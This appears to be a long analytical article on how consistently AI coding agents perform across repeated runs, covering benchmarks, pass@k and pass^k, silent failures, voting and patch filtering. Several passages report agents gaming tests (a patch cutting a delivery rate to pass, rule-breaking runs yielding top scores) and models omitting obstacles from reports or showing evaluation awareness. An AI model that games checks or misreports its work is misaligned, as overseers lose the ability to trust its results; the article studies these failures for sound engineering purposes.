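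A split between runs probably does the most damage when the agent makes a mistake and doesn't notice. In the Django run, the agent could have caught its syntax error by running the file. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this. It tested Claude Opus 5 on 17 engineering-simulation tasks, with five trials each. When the model wrote each program in a single pass, its estimated chance of succeeding on all three of three attempts was 65.9%. In an agent scaffold called OpenHands, that chance rose to 78.8%, while the chance of at least one success in three barely changed, from 90.6% to 91.2%. The scaffold seems to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do, while adding few new abilities. With only 17 tasks, the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

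### What deterministic inference would fix

He and colleagues rewrite the operations whose order of addition depends on the batch, so that the order stays the same whatever else the server is doing. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by Morph, a company that sells a code-editing model, reports that a thousand identical requests produced 80 different outputs before the change and only one after it. Morph puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%. LMSYS has built the method into its serving software, so teams that run their own open-weight models can use it, while teams that rent a hosted model need the vendor to implement it.

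Deterministic inference would be most useful for investigating failures. A team that had also recorded what the tools returned could replay the run that wrote a bad patch and see exactly where the agent went wrong. It could also rule out server load as the reason today's result differs from yesterday's.

Determinism would help much less with the next failing build. The model is sure to give the same output only if its input is identical, and a new build brings a new log, with at least new timestamps. Any of these differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. The agent would still fix some builds and fail on similar ones for no visible reason. Determinism also doesn't make a good patch more likely. An agent with an 80% chance of fixing a fault would produce one patch for that exact input and repeat it every time, whether or not it worked.

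Teams sometimes set the temperature to zero in the hope of repeatable behaviour, but this can reduce the number of tasks an agent resolves. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview resolved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and only 20.4% at zero in the same scaffold, although another model, Devstral-2, did equally well at both of its temperature settings. Inference can also be deterministic at higher temperatures, because a server can repeat a random draw by starting from the same seed.

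### Sixty thousand runs

Bjarnason and colleagues also measured how much the variation affects an agent's results. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperatures, zero and the setting the model's developers recommend. Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

Most published scores come from a single pass through the tasks. Here, each combination's best and worst passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Devstral-2 at temperature zero had the widest gap, with scores from 60.6% to 66.6%. Temperature zero did not reduce the spread for any model and sometimes increased it. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports a similar result for web development. Between two runs of one model at temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed from pass to fail or the reverse.

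A few points can decide which product looks best, but they understate how much happens on individual tasks. When one task changes from pass to fail, another often changes the other way and the total barely moves. Two measures keep track of the tasks themselves. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* do. If an agent attempts each of *N* tasks *m* times and succeeds *cᵢ* times on task *i*, the estimates are:

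pass@k = (1/*N*) × Σ [1 − C(*m* − *cᵢ*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)]

pass^k = (1/*N*) × Σ [C(*cᵢ*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)]

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Suppose an agent solves a task on six of ten runs, and *k* is 2. Both runs succeed in 15 of the 45 possible pairs, so pass^2 is 33%. Both fail in six pairs, so at least one succeeds in the other 39 and pass@2 is 87%. When *k* is 1, both measures equal the resolve rate.

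| Agent | One run | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |

Over five runs, Devstral-2 solved about 49% of tasks every time, failed about 24% every time and had mixed results on the remaining 27%. When its first run on a task succeeded, the next four all succeeded about 77% of the time (49.1 / 63.5), compared with 45% for DeepSWE-preview. After a failed first run, Devstral-2 had about a 35% chance of succeeding at least once in four more tries.

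The scaffold also affected how much results varied between runs. With R2E-Gym at temperature zero, Devstral-2 resolved only 35.4% of tasks in one run, but allowing five runs raised this by 24.9 points, about twice the gain with nano-agent. The model could still solve many tasks with the less suitable scaffold, but whether it did so in a given run depended more on chance.

According to *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, pass^k describes future runs only if the attempts are independent of one another and the configuration stays fixed. If the vendor updates the model after the shop measures pass^5 in March, that figure may be of little use for predicting runs in April.

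SWE-bench Verified may make agents look steadier than they are. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, after an audit of 138 of its problems found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. There was also evidence that leading models had memorised the published fixes. An agent's result stays the same from run to run when a test wrongly rejects every correct patch or when the model has memorised the fix. Both would be less common on a company's private code.

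### Steady totals, changing results

*DevOps-Gym* comes closer to the work of a CI pipeline, with tasks that include repairing builds and fixing bugs in Java and Go projects. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) picked 50 of its tasks at random and ran two agents on them five times. Claude Code with Claude 4 Sonnet solved 16% to 22% per run, and OpenHands with o4-mini solved 14% to 20%. Tang and colleagues conclude that their results are not sensitive to randomness.

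That is fair for the benchmark's average scores, but much of the steadiness comes from tasks the agent never solves. Claude Code failed 37 of the 50 tasks on every run. It solved the other 13 at least once, but an average run solved only nine or ten of them. Both models date from 2025, and a stronger agent would leave fewer tasks unsolved on every run.

Podivilov and colleagues found a sharper contrast between stable overall scores and varying results on individual tasks. They ran a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, five times on 16 programming scenarios, each with two kinds of simulated user, for 32 cases in total. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. On the formal checks, the model passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Of its 44 failed checks, 39 were in cases that it passed on another run.

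Patches would probably vary less in a pipeline than they did in this study. The researchers chose GLM-5.1 because they expected it to be unstable. A second language model also played the user, so some of the variation may have come from its messages, which an agent fixing a failing build would not receive.

A study from IBM Research shows the same pattern in scanning code for security flaws. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) scanned one version of the Python image library Pillow ten times, using the same model to judge the same 8,115 places in the code each time. The scans reported similar numbers of flaws, between 125 and 147 each, but their lists differed. Together they reported 243 different places, of which only 56 appeared in all ten lists and 55 appeared in just one.

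The model gave the same verdict in all ten scans on 93.1% of the places in the code. It judged the places in small batches, and when its verdicts changed between scans, they tended to change for several places in the same batch, with almost no link between batches. Wu and colleagues infer that a batch behaves partly like a single decision. If patching works the same way, an agent that repairs five files in one session could get all five wrong because of one misreading, so it would be a mistake to count them as five independent successes or failures.

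Two runs can also reach the same result using very different numbers of tokens. Drăgoi (2026), in *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex ten times on each of about 25 Java tasks. On a rewritten version of one task, Codex used from 1.7 million to 19.1 million tokens and got the same score every time. The average run-to-run standard deviation in score was 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex, mostly because of occasional runs whose code did not compile. Compile failures are the least worrying kind of variation for an unattended pipeline, because the build stops those patches at once.

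### Models from late 2026

Newer models solve far more tasks, but their results still vary from run to run. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) planted security flaws in real projects and asked agents to find and repair them without saying what the flaws were. Each agent had four attempts at each of 250 tasks.

| Agent | Average success | Solved 4 of 4 | Mixed | Solved 0 of 4 |
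|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 132 | 66 | 52 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 138 | 44 | 68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 92 | 92 | 66 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average success rate of the 11 agents tested. GPT-6 Astra ranked fourth on average but solved the most tasks four times out of four. Still, GPT-6 Astra solved 18% of the tasks on some attempts but not others, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 26%. Some of the consistent failures may not reflect a lack of skill, because the researchers counted refusals by the model's safety filter as failures.

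Harder tasks produce more variation. Vrdoljak and colleagues had engineers write 100 demanding tasks and ran seven models five times on each. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and on all five runs for nine of them, so its result varied on the other 38. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit at least once on 36 tasks and on all five runs for 15. Because the researchers selected the tasks for difficulty, many of them are at the edge of what the models can do, where luck matters most, whereas a typical CI queue contains many easier faults.

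How much results vary between runs also depends on the kind of task. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), which tests agents on software with a visual interface, GPT-6 Astra had mixed results over three attempts on 14% of web tasks and 28% of game tasks.

### Two agents with the same resolve rate

If the shop's steady and erratic agents both had a resolve rate of 80%, Agent A, the steady one, would solve the same 80% of faults on every run and never solve the rest. Agent B, the erratic one, would have an 80% chance of solving any given fault on every attempt.

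| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a single patch is wrong | 20% | 20% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Agent B's pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and its outcome consistency, the measure from the Princeton study, is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. Agent A looks far more reliable on both measures. But if the shop takes one patch from each agent for each of 100 new faults, it should expect 20 wrong patches from each, because stability does not make the next patch more likely to be right.

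Whether an agent fails on the same faults every time does affect what the shop can learn from a trial. If each agent tries 100 past faults once, both will probably fix about 80. In a second trial on the same 100, agent B would fail on a largely different set, which would sharpen the shop's estimate of its success rate. Agent A's results would add nothing, so the shop would have to test it on new faults to learn more. The shop can send the faults agent A can't fix to a programmer in advance only if they share something visible before the agent starts, as the version conflicts did. Otherwise, the shop knows that agent A will fail on about one new fault in five but can't predict which ones.

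Retries never help agent A but help agent B a great deal, provided there is a way to tell good patches from bad ones. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) similarly separate failures caused by a hard issue, a weak model or a bad run, and a retry helps only with the last kind. In repeated runs of two older Llama models on 522 issues, they attribute 53% of the variation in results to the difficulty of the issue and 42% to differences between runs. Both kinds of failure are therefore common, and a real agent is a mixture of A and B. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives agents long chains of coding requests. Every model failed 44 of the chains on the first attempt, and every model failed 19 of those on all eight attempts.

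People often credit a second model for gains that come from making a second attempt. Shi and Assunção imagine one model that solves any issue with a probability of 70% and another with a probability of 60%. Running each once gives an 88% chance that at least one succeeds, but running the better model twice gives a 91% chance.

A pipeline uses tests to decide whether to retry a patch, but some wrong patches pass. Suppose the shop's tests pass every correct patch and one in four wrong ones. With a single attempt at each of 100 faults, either agent gets five wrong patches past the tests. If the pipeline instead retries rejected patches, up to five attempts in all, Agent B gets about six wrong patches through, and nearly all the other faults end with a correct one. If Agent A writes a different wrong patch each time, every retry on its 20 impossible faults is another chance for a wrong patch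 to pass, and about 15 of those faults end with a wrong patch in the codebase. Limiting retries therefore helps keep wrong patches out of the codebase and also saves money.

Choosing the best of several attempts carries a related risk, because the highest-scoring attempt may have broken the rules. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and keeping the best of three attempts reliably gave a better program than taking one. But ten of their 312 main runs broke the rules about which data the program could use, and those ten included the seven highest scores. The researchers got their gain by rejecting those runs before choosing among the rest.

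Stability also affects whether errors repeat. The same faulty delivery rule might be copied into 50 of the shop's services, with the agent patching each copy separately. If agent A cannot solve the fault, all 50 patches will be wrong. Agent B will get about ten wrong, scattered among the 50. Over many such faults, the two agents produce the same number of bad patches on average, but agent A's come in large groups, which could do more damage before anyone reacts. Agent A's bad patches are also easier to prevent, because the shop can merge one patch, have a programmer check it, and hold back the other 49 until then. With agent B, the programmer would have to check all 50.

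## Does a stable agent write correct patches?

An agent can be perfectly stable and still write the same incorrect patch on five runs out of five. The shop's test fails because the delivery charge for ten items is too high, and an agent could make it pass by cutting the higher delivery rate to match the lower one. If no other test checks the higher rate, the build passes and the shop undercharges for every large order.

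People who design exams and psychological tests distinguish repeatability from validity. A measurement is repeatable if it gives the same result each time, and valid if it measures what it should. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too heavy is repeatable but not valid.

### Always submitted, always wrong

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) looked for this combination in coding agents. Mehta ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, ten from each of five Python projects. All four models used a minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, with a temperature of 0.5 and a limit of 250 steps. An agent could end a run by submitting a patch, submitting nothing or running out of steps.

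Mehta calls a task a silent semantic failure if the agent submits a patch on all five runs and every patch fails the tests. The failure is silent because each run ends normally, with no crash or empty patch, and semantic because the code is well formed but does the wrong thing.

| Model | Runs with a patch | Runs resolved | Silent failures (of 50 tasks) | Silent semantic failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
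| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

The last column is the share of an agent's failing runs that come from silent failures:

Silent semantic failure rate = (silent-failure tasks × 5) / (all runs that failed)

GPT-5 had 19 such tasks, which account for 95 runs. It failed 139 of its 250 runs, so its rate is 95/139, or 68%.

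The rate covers only failures, so it is hard to interpret without the resolve rate. An agent that failed only one task in 200, but failed it on every run, would score 100%. The rate also depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task will fail it five times in a row 59% of the time. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) gives the same warning about its own eight-run experiment, where the figure is 43%.

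Gemini's failures were easier to spot. On five tasks it never submitted anything. On one of these, it repeated the same search commands until step 250 in all five runs. That wastes money, but a pipeline can detect the missing patch and alert a programmer.

### Newer agents

Newer models have superseded all four of these models. The later repeated-run studies do not report a silent semantic failure rate, but an upper bound can be calculated from their figures. An agent that never solves a task fails every run on it, so the share of failing runs that come from never-solved tasks is (1 − pass@k) / (1 − resolve rate). The silent semantic failure rate equals this share if the agent always submits a patch and is lower if it sometimes submits nothing.

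*Multi-step SWE* (2026) ran nine frontier models four times on each of 69 long tasks and gave credit only if the agent got every step right. *GameLogicBench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of its game-programming tasks. The table also includes results from CWE-bench, the benchmark of planted security flaws.

| Agent | Tasks | Runs per task | Failing runs from never-solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
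| GPT-5 | Mehta's 50 tasks | 5 | 68% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Game programming | 3 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Planted security flaws | 4 | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Planted security flaws | 4 | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Long multi-step tasks | 4 | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Long multi-step tasks | 4 | 92% |

So most failures of current agents on hard tasks still come from tasks they fail every time. The more often an agent gives up, the fewer of these failures are silent. The small agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* submitted a patch in 93% of its unsolved runs. Of the 1,100 failed runs by lightweight agents studied in *Pairing Matters* (2026), 35.1% ended in loops or an exhausted budget, which a pipeline would detect, and 32.9% produced a wrong or incomplete fix.

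Agents may have few failures of any kind on easier tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired a popular benchmark built from real projects, and Claude Opus 5 then resolved all but four of its 642 tasks. The model may have remembered some of the fixes, since the projects had published them before it was trained.

### How often are results all or nothing?

Mehta reports that almost every task was solved on all five runs or on none. Bjarnason and colleagues found much more variation on the full benchmark, where Devstral-2 had mixed results on about 27% of tasks over five runs and DeepSWE-preview on about 37%.

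The two studies' results are closer than they look. GPT-5 solved 31 of Mehta's tasks at least once. If it had solved each of them in all five runs, it would have had 155 successes, but it had 111. A task solved at least once can account for at most four of the 44 missing successes, so at least 11 of the 50 tasks, or 22%, had mixed results. With only 50 tasks, chance could easily explain the gap between 22% and 27%.

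Some real differences probably remain. DeepSWE-preview is a weaker model than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so more tasks were at the edge of its ability, and it ran at temperature 1. Temperature probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Devstral-2 ran at 0.2, below Mehta's 0.5. The number of runs also matters, since a task that fails in all five runs may succeed at least once in ten, but the percentages above already use five runs for both studies. Mehta also took equal numbers of tasks from five projects, whereas the full benchmark covers 12 projects in unequal numbers.

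Faulty tests, which can reject every correct patch, also make a task's attempts more likely to all pass or all fail. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on their repaired tasks. The choice of task explained only 32% of the variation in results, and 65% remained unexplained after they also accounted for the model and the scaffold. Each combination had one attempt per task, so the unexplained part includes both luck and each model's particular weaknesses.

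### Why the same mistake comes back

Mehta found that an agent's five wrong patches for a task resembled one another, whereas they should differ if the agent failed at random. GPT-5's silent failures had an average text overlap of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for patches from different tasks. Mehta concluded that the agent misreads the issue in the same way each time and writes the same wrong fix.

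This comparison is a weak test, because any two patches for one task are likely to edit the same files. A better baseline would be the similarity between repeated correct patches. Mehta does not report that figure, but does report the average similarity of each model's patches across all 50 tasks, apparently on the same scale. That average is 0.29 for GPT-5, and for all four models it is within 0.05 of the figure for silent failures, so the agents seem to have repeated themselves about as much when they were right as when they were wrong.

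Misreading the issue is only one source of wrong patches. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined the reasoning behind 188 failing patches and found that in 127 of them, at least one false claim led directly to the defect. About a third of those claims concerned the requirements, and most of the others concerned what the existing code did or how the fix would work. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2's patch for Navidrome, a music server, was based on the false claim that one permission check covered every change to a playlist. The check covered only changes to the tracks, so other users could still overwrite a public playlist's details.

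Different models often failed on the same tasks. Mehta's overlap figure implies that 17 of GPT-5's 19 silent failures were also silent failures for Llama 4, when chance would give 12 or 13. Eight of the 50 tasks were not solved by any model on any run. Mehta calls such tasks interpretation traps, where the obvious reading of the issue suggests the wrong fix.

The paper's main example of a misreading may have another explanation. When a user adds a certain kind of array to a table in Astropy, an astronomy library, the library converts it to a special type. The reference fix deletes the conversion. Claude and GPT-5 kept it and added a warning that it would change, and both failed on all five runs. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) reprints the issue, which proposes adding that warning now and removing the conversion in a later version. The agents followed the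 first step of this proposal, but the tests checked that the conversion was already gone.

Flawed tasks like this one are common among those that agents keep failing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. In 35.5% of them the tests required one particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned. The audit, which led OpenAI to drop the benchmark, also found that Claude Opus 4.5 could recite the deleted Astropy code from memory, so a newer model's success on that task might not show better understanding. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro are also broken.

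Correcting a task's instructions can turn consistent failures into successes. Dan and colleagues corrected the instructions for 27 tasks. Every agent configuration had failed 18 of the 27 before the correction, and all the frontier systems solved 15 afterwards. In one task, the agents had to list the applications on a Mac. They wrote `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample`, and the instructions didn't say to omit the extension. Once the instructions included this rule, every system passed.

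Some of Mehta's silent failures therefore probably stem from flaws in the task, not in the agent. This distinction matters less in a pipeline than in a benchmark. The RealSWE study found that real requests leave things out too. If the shop's ticket omits a rule and the agent makes the same wrong guess each time, the shop gets the same bad patch whoever is to blame. Rerunning the agent won't fix this, but a clearer ticket might.

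### Asking the agent to explain itself first

If misreadings cause many of the failures, making the agent commit to an interpretation before it edits anything might help. Mehta tried prompting the agent either to state its understanding of the bug and its plan, or to write a small failing test and run it.

| Prompt | Model | Resolve rate before | Resolve rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the interpretation | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.2% | 64.8% |
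| State the interpretation | GPT-5 | 44.4% | 46.0% |
| Write a failing test | GPT-5 | 44.4% | 44.0% |

Neither prompt had much effect overall. This makes sense if the agent has already settled on an interpretation, because it will state that interpretation confidently or write a test that confirms it. In the shop example, a test that expects the lower rate for ten items would pass after either the wrong fix or the right one.

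The test-writing prompt did shift results between projects. GPT-5 gained 4 to 6 percentage points on Astropy, Django and Matplotlib but lost 8 on SymPy and 10 on scikit-learn, where Mehta thinks writing the test used up effort the agent needed for the fix. GPT-5's silent failures fell from 19 tasks to 16. Part of that drop may be an artefact, because GPT-5 also submitted slightly fewer patches, and a task drops out of the count if even one of its five patches is missing. With 50 tasks, the experiment could rule out a large benefit but not a gain of a few points.

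### Three ways to be consistent

A team that wants to monitor stability has to decide what should stay the same. Mehta measured three things for each model:

- **Steps:** the standard deviation of the number of steps, divided by the average. Lower is more consistent.
- **Commands:** how similar the sequences of commands were from run to run, from 0 to 1.
- **Patches:** how similar the submitted patches were, from 0 to 1.

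| Model | Variation in steps | Similarity of commands | Similarity of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.7% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9% | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 | 30.3% | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.1% | 0.12 | 0.31 |

The measures are almost unrelated. Across the 200 combinations of model and task, variation in the number of steps had a correlation of 0.14 with differences in commands and slightly below zero with differences in patches. An agent can take 50 steps on every run and still write a different patch each time.

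The measures also predict correctness poorly. Claude's patches were the least alike, yet it resolved the most tasks. Gemini's were the most alike, partly because it repeated commands in loops. Variation in steps came closest to ranking the models correctly, with only GPT-5 and Gemini swapped, but four models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The smaller models in the Princeton study scored well on consistency partly because they kept failing the same tasks. In *SWE-NFI*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case when they asked agents to improve code, for example by adding documentation or handling errors better, without changing what it does. They ran eight combinations of model and scaffold five times on 188 tasks. They checked that each revision preserved the code's behaviour, then counted how many more of their quality rules it satisfied.

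A team choosing among the eight agents by lowest variance would have picked GPT-4.1 in mini-SWE-agent, which had identical scores on all five runs. On each run, 4.8% of its valid outputs passed the behaviour checks, and their average improvement was zero. OpenAI's Codex varied more, with 62.7% to 68.6% passing, but was far more useful. GPT-4.1 did much better in another scaffold, Aider, where 66.3% of its outputs passed. In mini-SWE-agent it spent about four seconds on each task, which suggests that it hardly attempted the work.

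### What agreement between runs is worth

Agreement between runs is some evidence that an agent is correct. In an earlier study of question answering by Mehta, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they took nearly the same actions on every run, and 41% to 65% of the time where their actions varied widely. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents that chose the same tools in the same order were more likely to succeed. Much of this is probably because agents tend to be both consistent and correct on easy tasks. On the hard questions in Mehta's earlier study, 52 of the 61 consistent cases were scored as wrong, though Mehta counts only about 70% of those as genuine errors.

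The coding results give a rough estimate of how much a team should trust agreement between runs. Claude solved 27 tasks on all five runs and had seven silent failures. So when it submitted five patches and all five had the same result, they were right 79% of the time, compared with 65% for a single run. GPT-5 solved at most 20 tasks on all five runs and had 19 silent failures, so its patches were right at most 51% of the time when their results agreed, compared with 44% for a single run. Five runs cost five times as much as one, and for GPT-5 they would have added very little confidence. In a real pipeline, a team would also have to judge agreement from the patches alone, without knowing which ones passed the hidden tests.

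Majority voting has the same weakness, because it removes random errors but not errors the agent repeats on every run. Suppose the shop runs each agent five times and merges the most common fix, and that wrong fixes agree with one another. If both agents again resolve 80% of faults, voting raises the erratic agent's rate to 94% but leaves the steady agent's at 80%.

Counting the votes is also hard. *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (2026) found that voting on the text of code does not work, because `range(n)` and `range(0, n)` do the same thing but count as different answers. The alternative is to run the candidate programs on the same inputs and compare their outputs. In an example from *ExeCRE* (2026) with seven programs and two kinds of bug, most inputs triggered one bug at a time and the correct programs won the vote. But one input triggered both bugs, and four faulty programs formed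 a majority for the same wrong answer. *ExeCRE* reduces this problem by estimating how often each program is wrong across all the inputs and giving less weight to the unreliable ones. That should help when the faulty programs disagree on some inputs, but not when they all share one misunderstanding.

Using different models or programming languages does not make the votes independent either. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) ran a million random tests on many versions of one program, which agents had written from the same specification. Groups of versions, including versions in different languages, failed on exactly the same inputs. The main causes were ordinary coding errors, so versions can fail together without misreading the specification in the same way. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) measured the benefit of consensus directly, using GPT-5 on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.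 The resolve rate rose by 3.0 percentage points with consensus, a gain that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

Monitoring that checks only whether runs finish and produce a patch would miss silent failures. GPT-5 had the highest submit rate of Mehta's four models, and Gemini had clearly the lowest. Yet Gemini's resolve rate was higher than GPT-5's, although the margins of error overlap with 50 tasks.

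When a failed test starts the agent in a CI pipeline, the same test will reject many wrong fixes, so those failures are not silent. SWE-bench is harsher because it hides the deciding tests from the agent. The risk in a pipeline comes from faults that no existing test covers, such as a crash in the live shop, and from side effects such as the change to the higher delivery rate. Mehta did not measure how many of the silent failures would have passed the projects' existing tests. A team would need that figure before letting such patches merge unread.

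## Can an agent or a second model tell which patches will fail?

With selective acceptance, an unattended pipeline merges a patch that passes its tests only if some signal also marks it as safe. It sends the other patches to a programmer or discards them. Coverage is the share of patches that the pipeline merges, and the error rate is the share of merged patches that are wrong. A stricter filter usually lowers both coverage and the error rate.

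Suppose the shop's agent writes 1,000 patches, of which 700 are right. A filter accepts 90% of the right patches and 20% of the wrong ones, so the pipeline merges 630 right patches and 60 wrong ones. Coverage is 69%, and 8.7% of the merged patches are wrong (60 / 690), compared with 30% without the filter. To cut the error rate to 1% while still accepting 90% of the right patches, the filter could accept only about six of the 300 wrong patches, or 2%.

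If *r* is the share of patches that are right before filtering, *a* the share of right patches accepted and *b* the share of wrong patches accepted, then:

Error rate = (1 − *r*)*b* / [*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*]

The error rate therefore falls if either the agent or the filter improves. If 900 of the 1,000 patches were right, the same filter would leave an error rate of 2.4%.

Studies of these signals mostly report AUROC, the chance that a correct patch scores higher than an incorrect one. The table converts AUROC into coverage for the shop's original 1,000 patches. The conversion treats the scores of correct and incorrect patches as two bell curves of equal width, which is an approximation.

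| AUROC of the signal | Patches merged at a 1% error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | about 8 |
| 0.85 | about 50 |
| 0.93 | about 280 |
| 0.99 | about 635 |

The filter in the example has an AUROC of about 0.93. The shop could reach a 1% error rate by making the filter stricter, but coverage would fall from 69% to less than 30%.

### The agent's own confidence

The easiest check is to ask the agent to estimate whether its patch is right. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They then gave each patch to a fresh agent built on the same model and asked how likely the patch was to be correct. They also asked for a prediction before any attempt, when the agent had seen only the task and the code.

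| Model | Average prediction for finished patches | Actual success | AUROC, finished patch | AUROC, before any attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT's predictions to match actual results, its average calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't change how the patches rank against one another. Across the three models, a pipeline that merged every patch rated 70% or higher would have accepted 72% of the failing patches, when the shop can tolerate about 2%.

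Seeing the patch seemed to make the predictions slightly worse, although the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues think a plausible patch is reassuring. Before attempting to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not find the setting's exact name. After reading a tidy patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed. Watching the work in progress didn't help much either. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of its runs, and the average drop was slightly larger in successful runs than in failed ones.

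Asking the agent to look for bugs before rating the patch worked better for Claude and Gemini. In one task, a failing patch added an identifier to the list of fields that a library catalogue fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, because it found that the output code would still omit the identifier. This prompt raised AUROC to 0.64 for Claude and 0.57 for Gemini, at more than twice the cost per patch. For GPT, it lowered the ratings of good and bad patches by about the same amount, so it didn't help tell them apart.

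These figures probably understate what a current pipeline could achieve, because the reviewing agents could read the code but not run it. Some patches scored as failures may also have been correct, if OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken is right. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports slightly more positive results. It finds that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking attempts but too high to read as a probability.

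Models seem to give better answers to narrower questions. A patch fails if it misses a single edge case, so a rating for the whole patch has to cover every way it could go wrong. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models' confidence was much more accurate when they rated only the requirement that a reviewer had challenged. The shop could ask separately whether ten items get the low rate and whether eleven still get the high one. Without a reviewer, though, something else has to list the requirements, and if the list omits the higher rate, these checks would miss the bad patch that cuts it.

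Past results are a better guide to which patches will fail than an agent's introspection. The method in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) bases its estimate on a stored bank of earlier attempts. On SWE-bench Verified it reached an AUROC of 0.775 to 0.846, depending on the model, compared with 0.595 to 0.806 for a verifier trained to judge the patch. Its accuracy improved as the bank grew, which should suit a team with a long CI history. But on the assumptions in the table above, an AUROC of 0.85 would let the shop merge only about 50 of its 1,000 patches at a 1% error rate.

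### The agent's own report

A pipeline might also hold back any patch whose closing report from the agent mentions a problem, but this works only if the agent reports the problems it had. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests both new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

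Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes another finding in OpenAI's system card, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. If it does know, its reports in ordinary use could be less complete than its reports during evaluation. A pipeline can avoid part of this problem by taking facts from its own logs instead of the agent's reports. If the package server was down and the tests never ran, the log will show it whether or not the agent mentions it.

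### Warning signs during a run

The log of a run is harder to embellish than the agent's own report, and its length is easy to measure. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs of two agents, OpenHands and SWE-agent, were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones. But harder tasks take longer and fail more often whatever the agent does, so a long run is not in itself a reason to distrust a patch. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared agents on 416 tasks that some solved and others didn't. When it compared runs on the same task, the successful ones were longer.

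Mehta likewise found more silent failures in shorter runs, perhaps because an agent that settles on a wrong interpretation early also finishes early. The correlation was weak (−0.26), and some of it may reflect differences between models, since GPT-5 averaged 10.5 steps and Claude 53.3.

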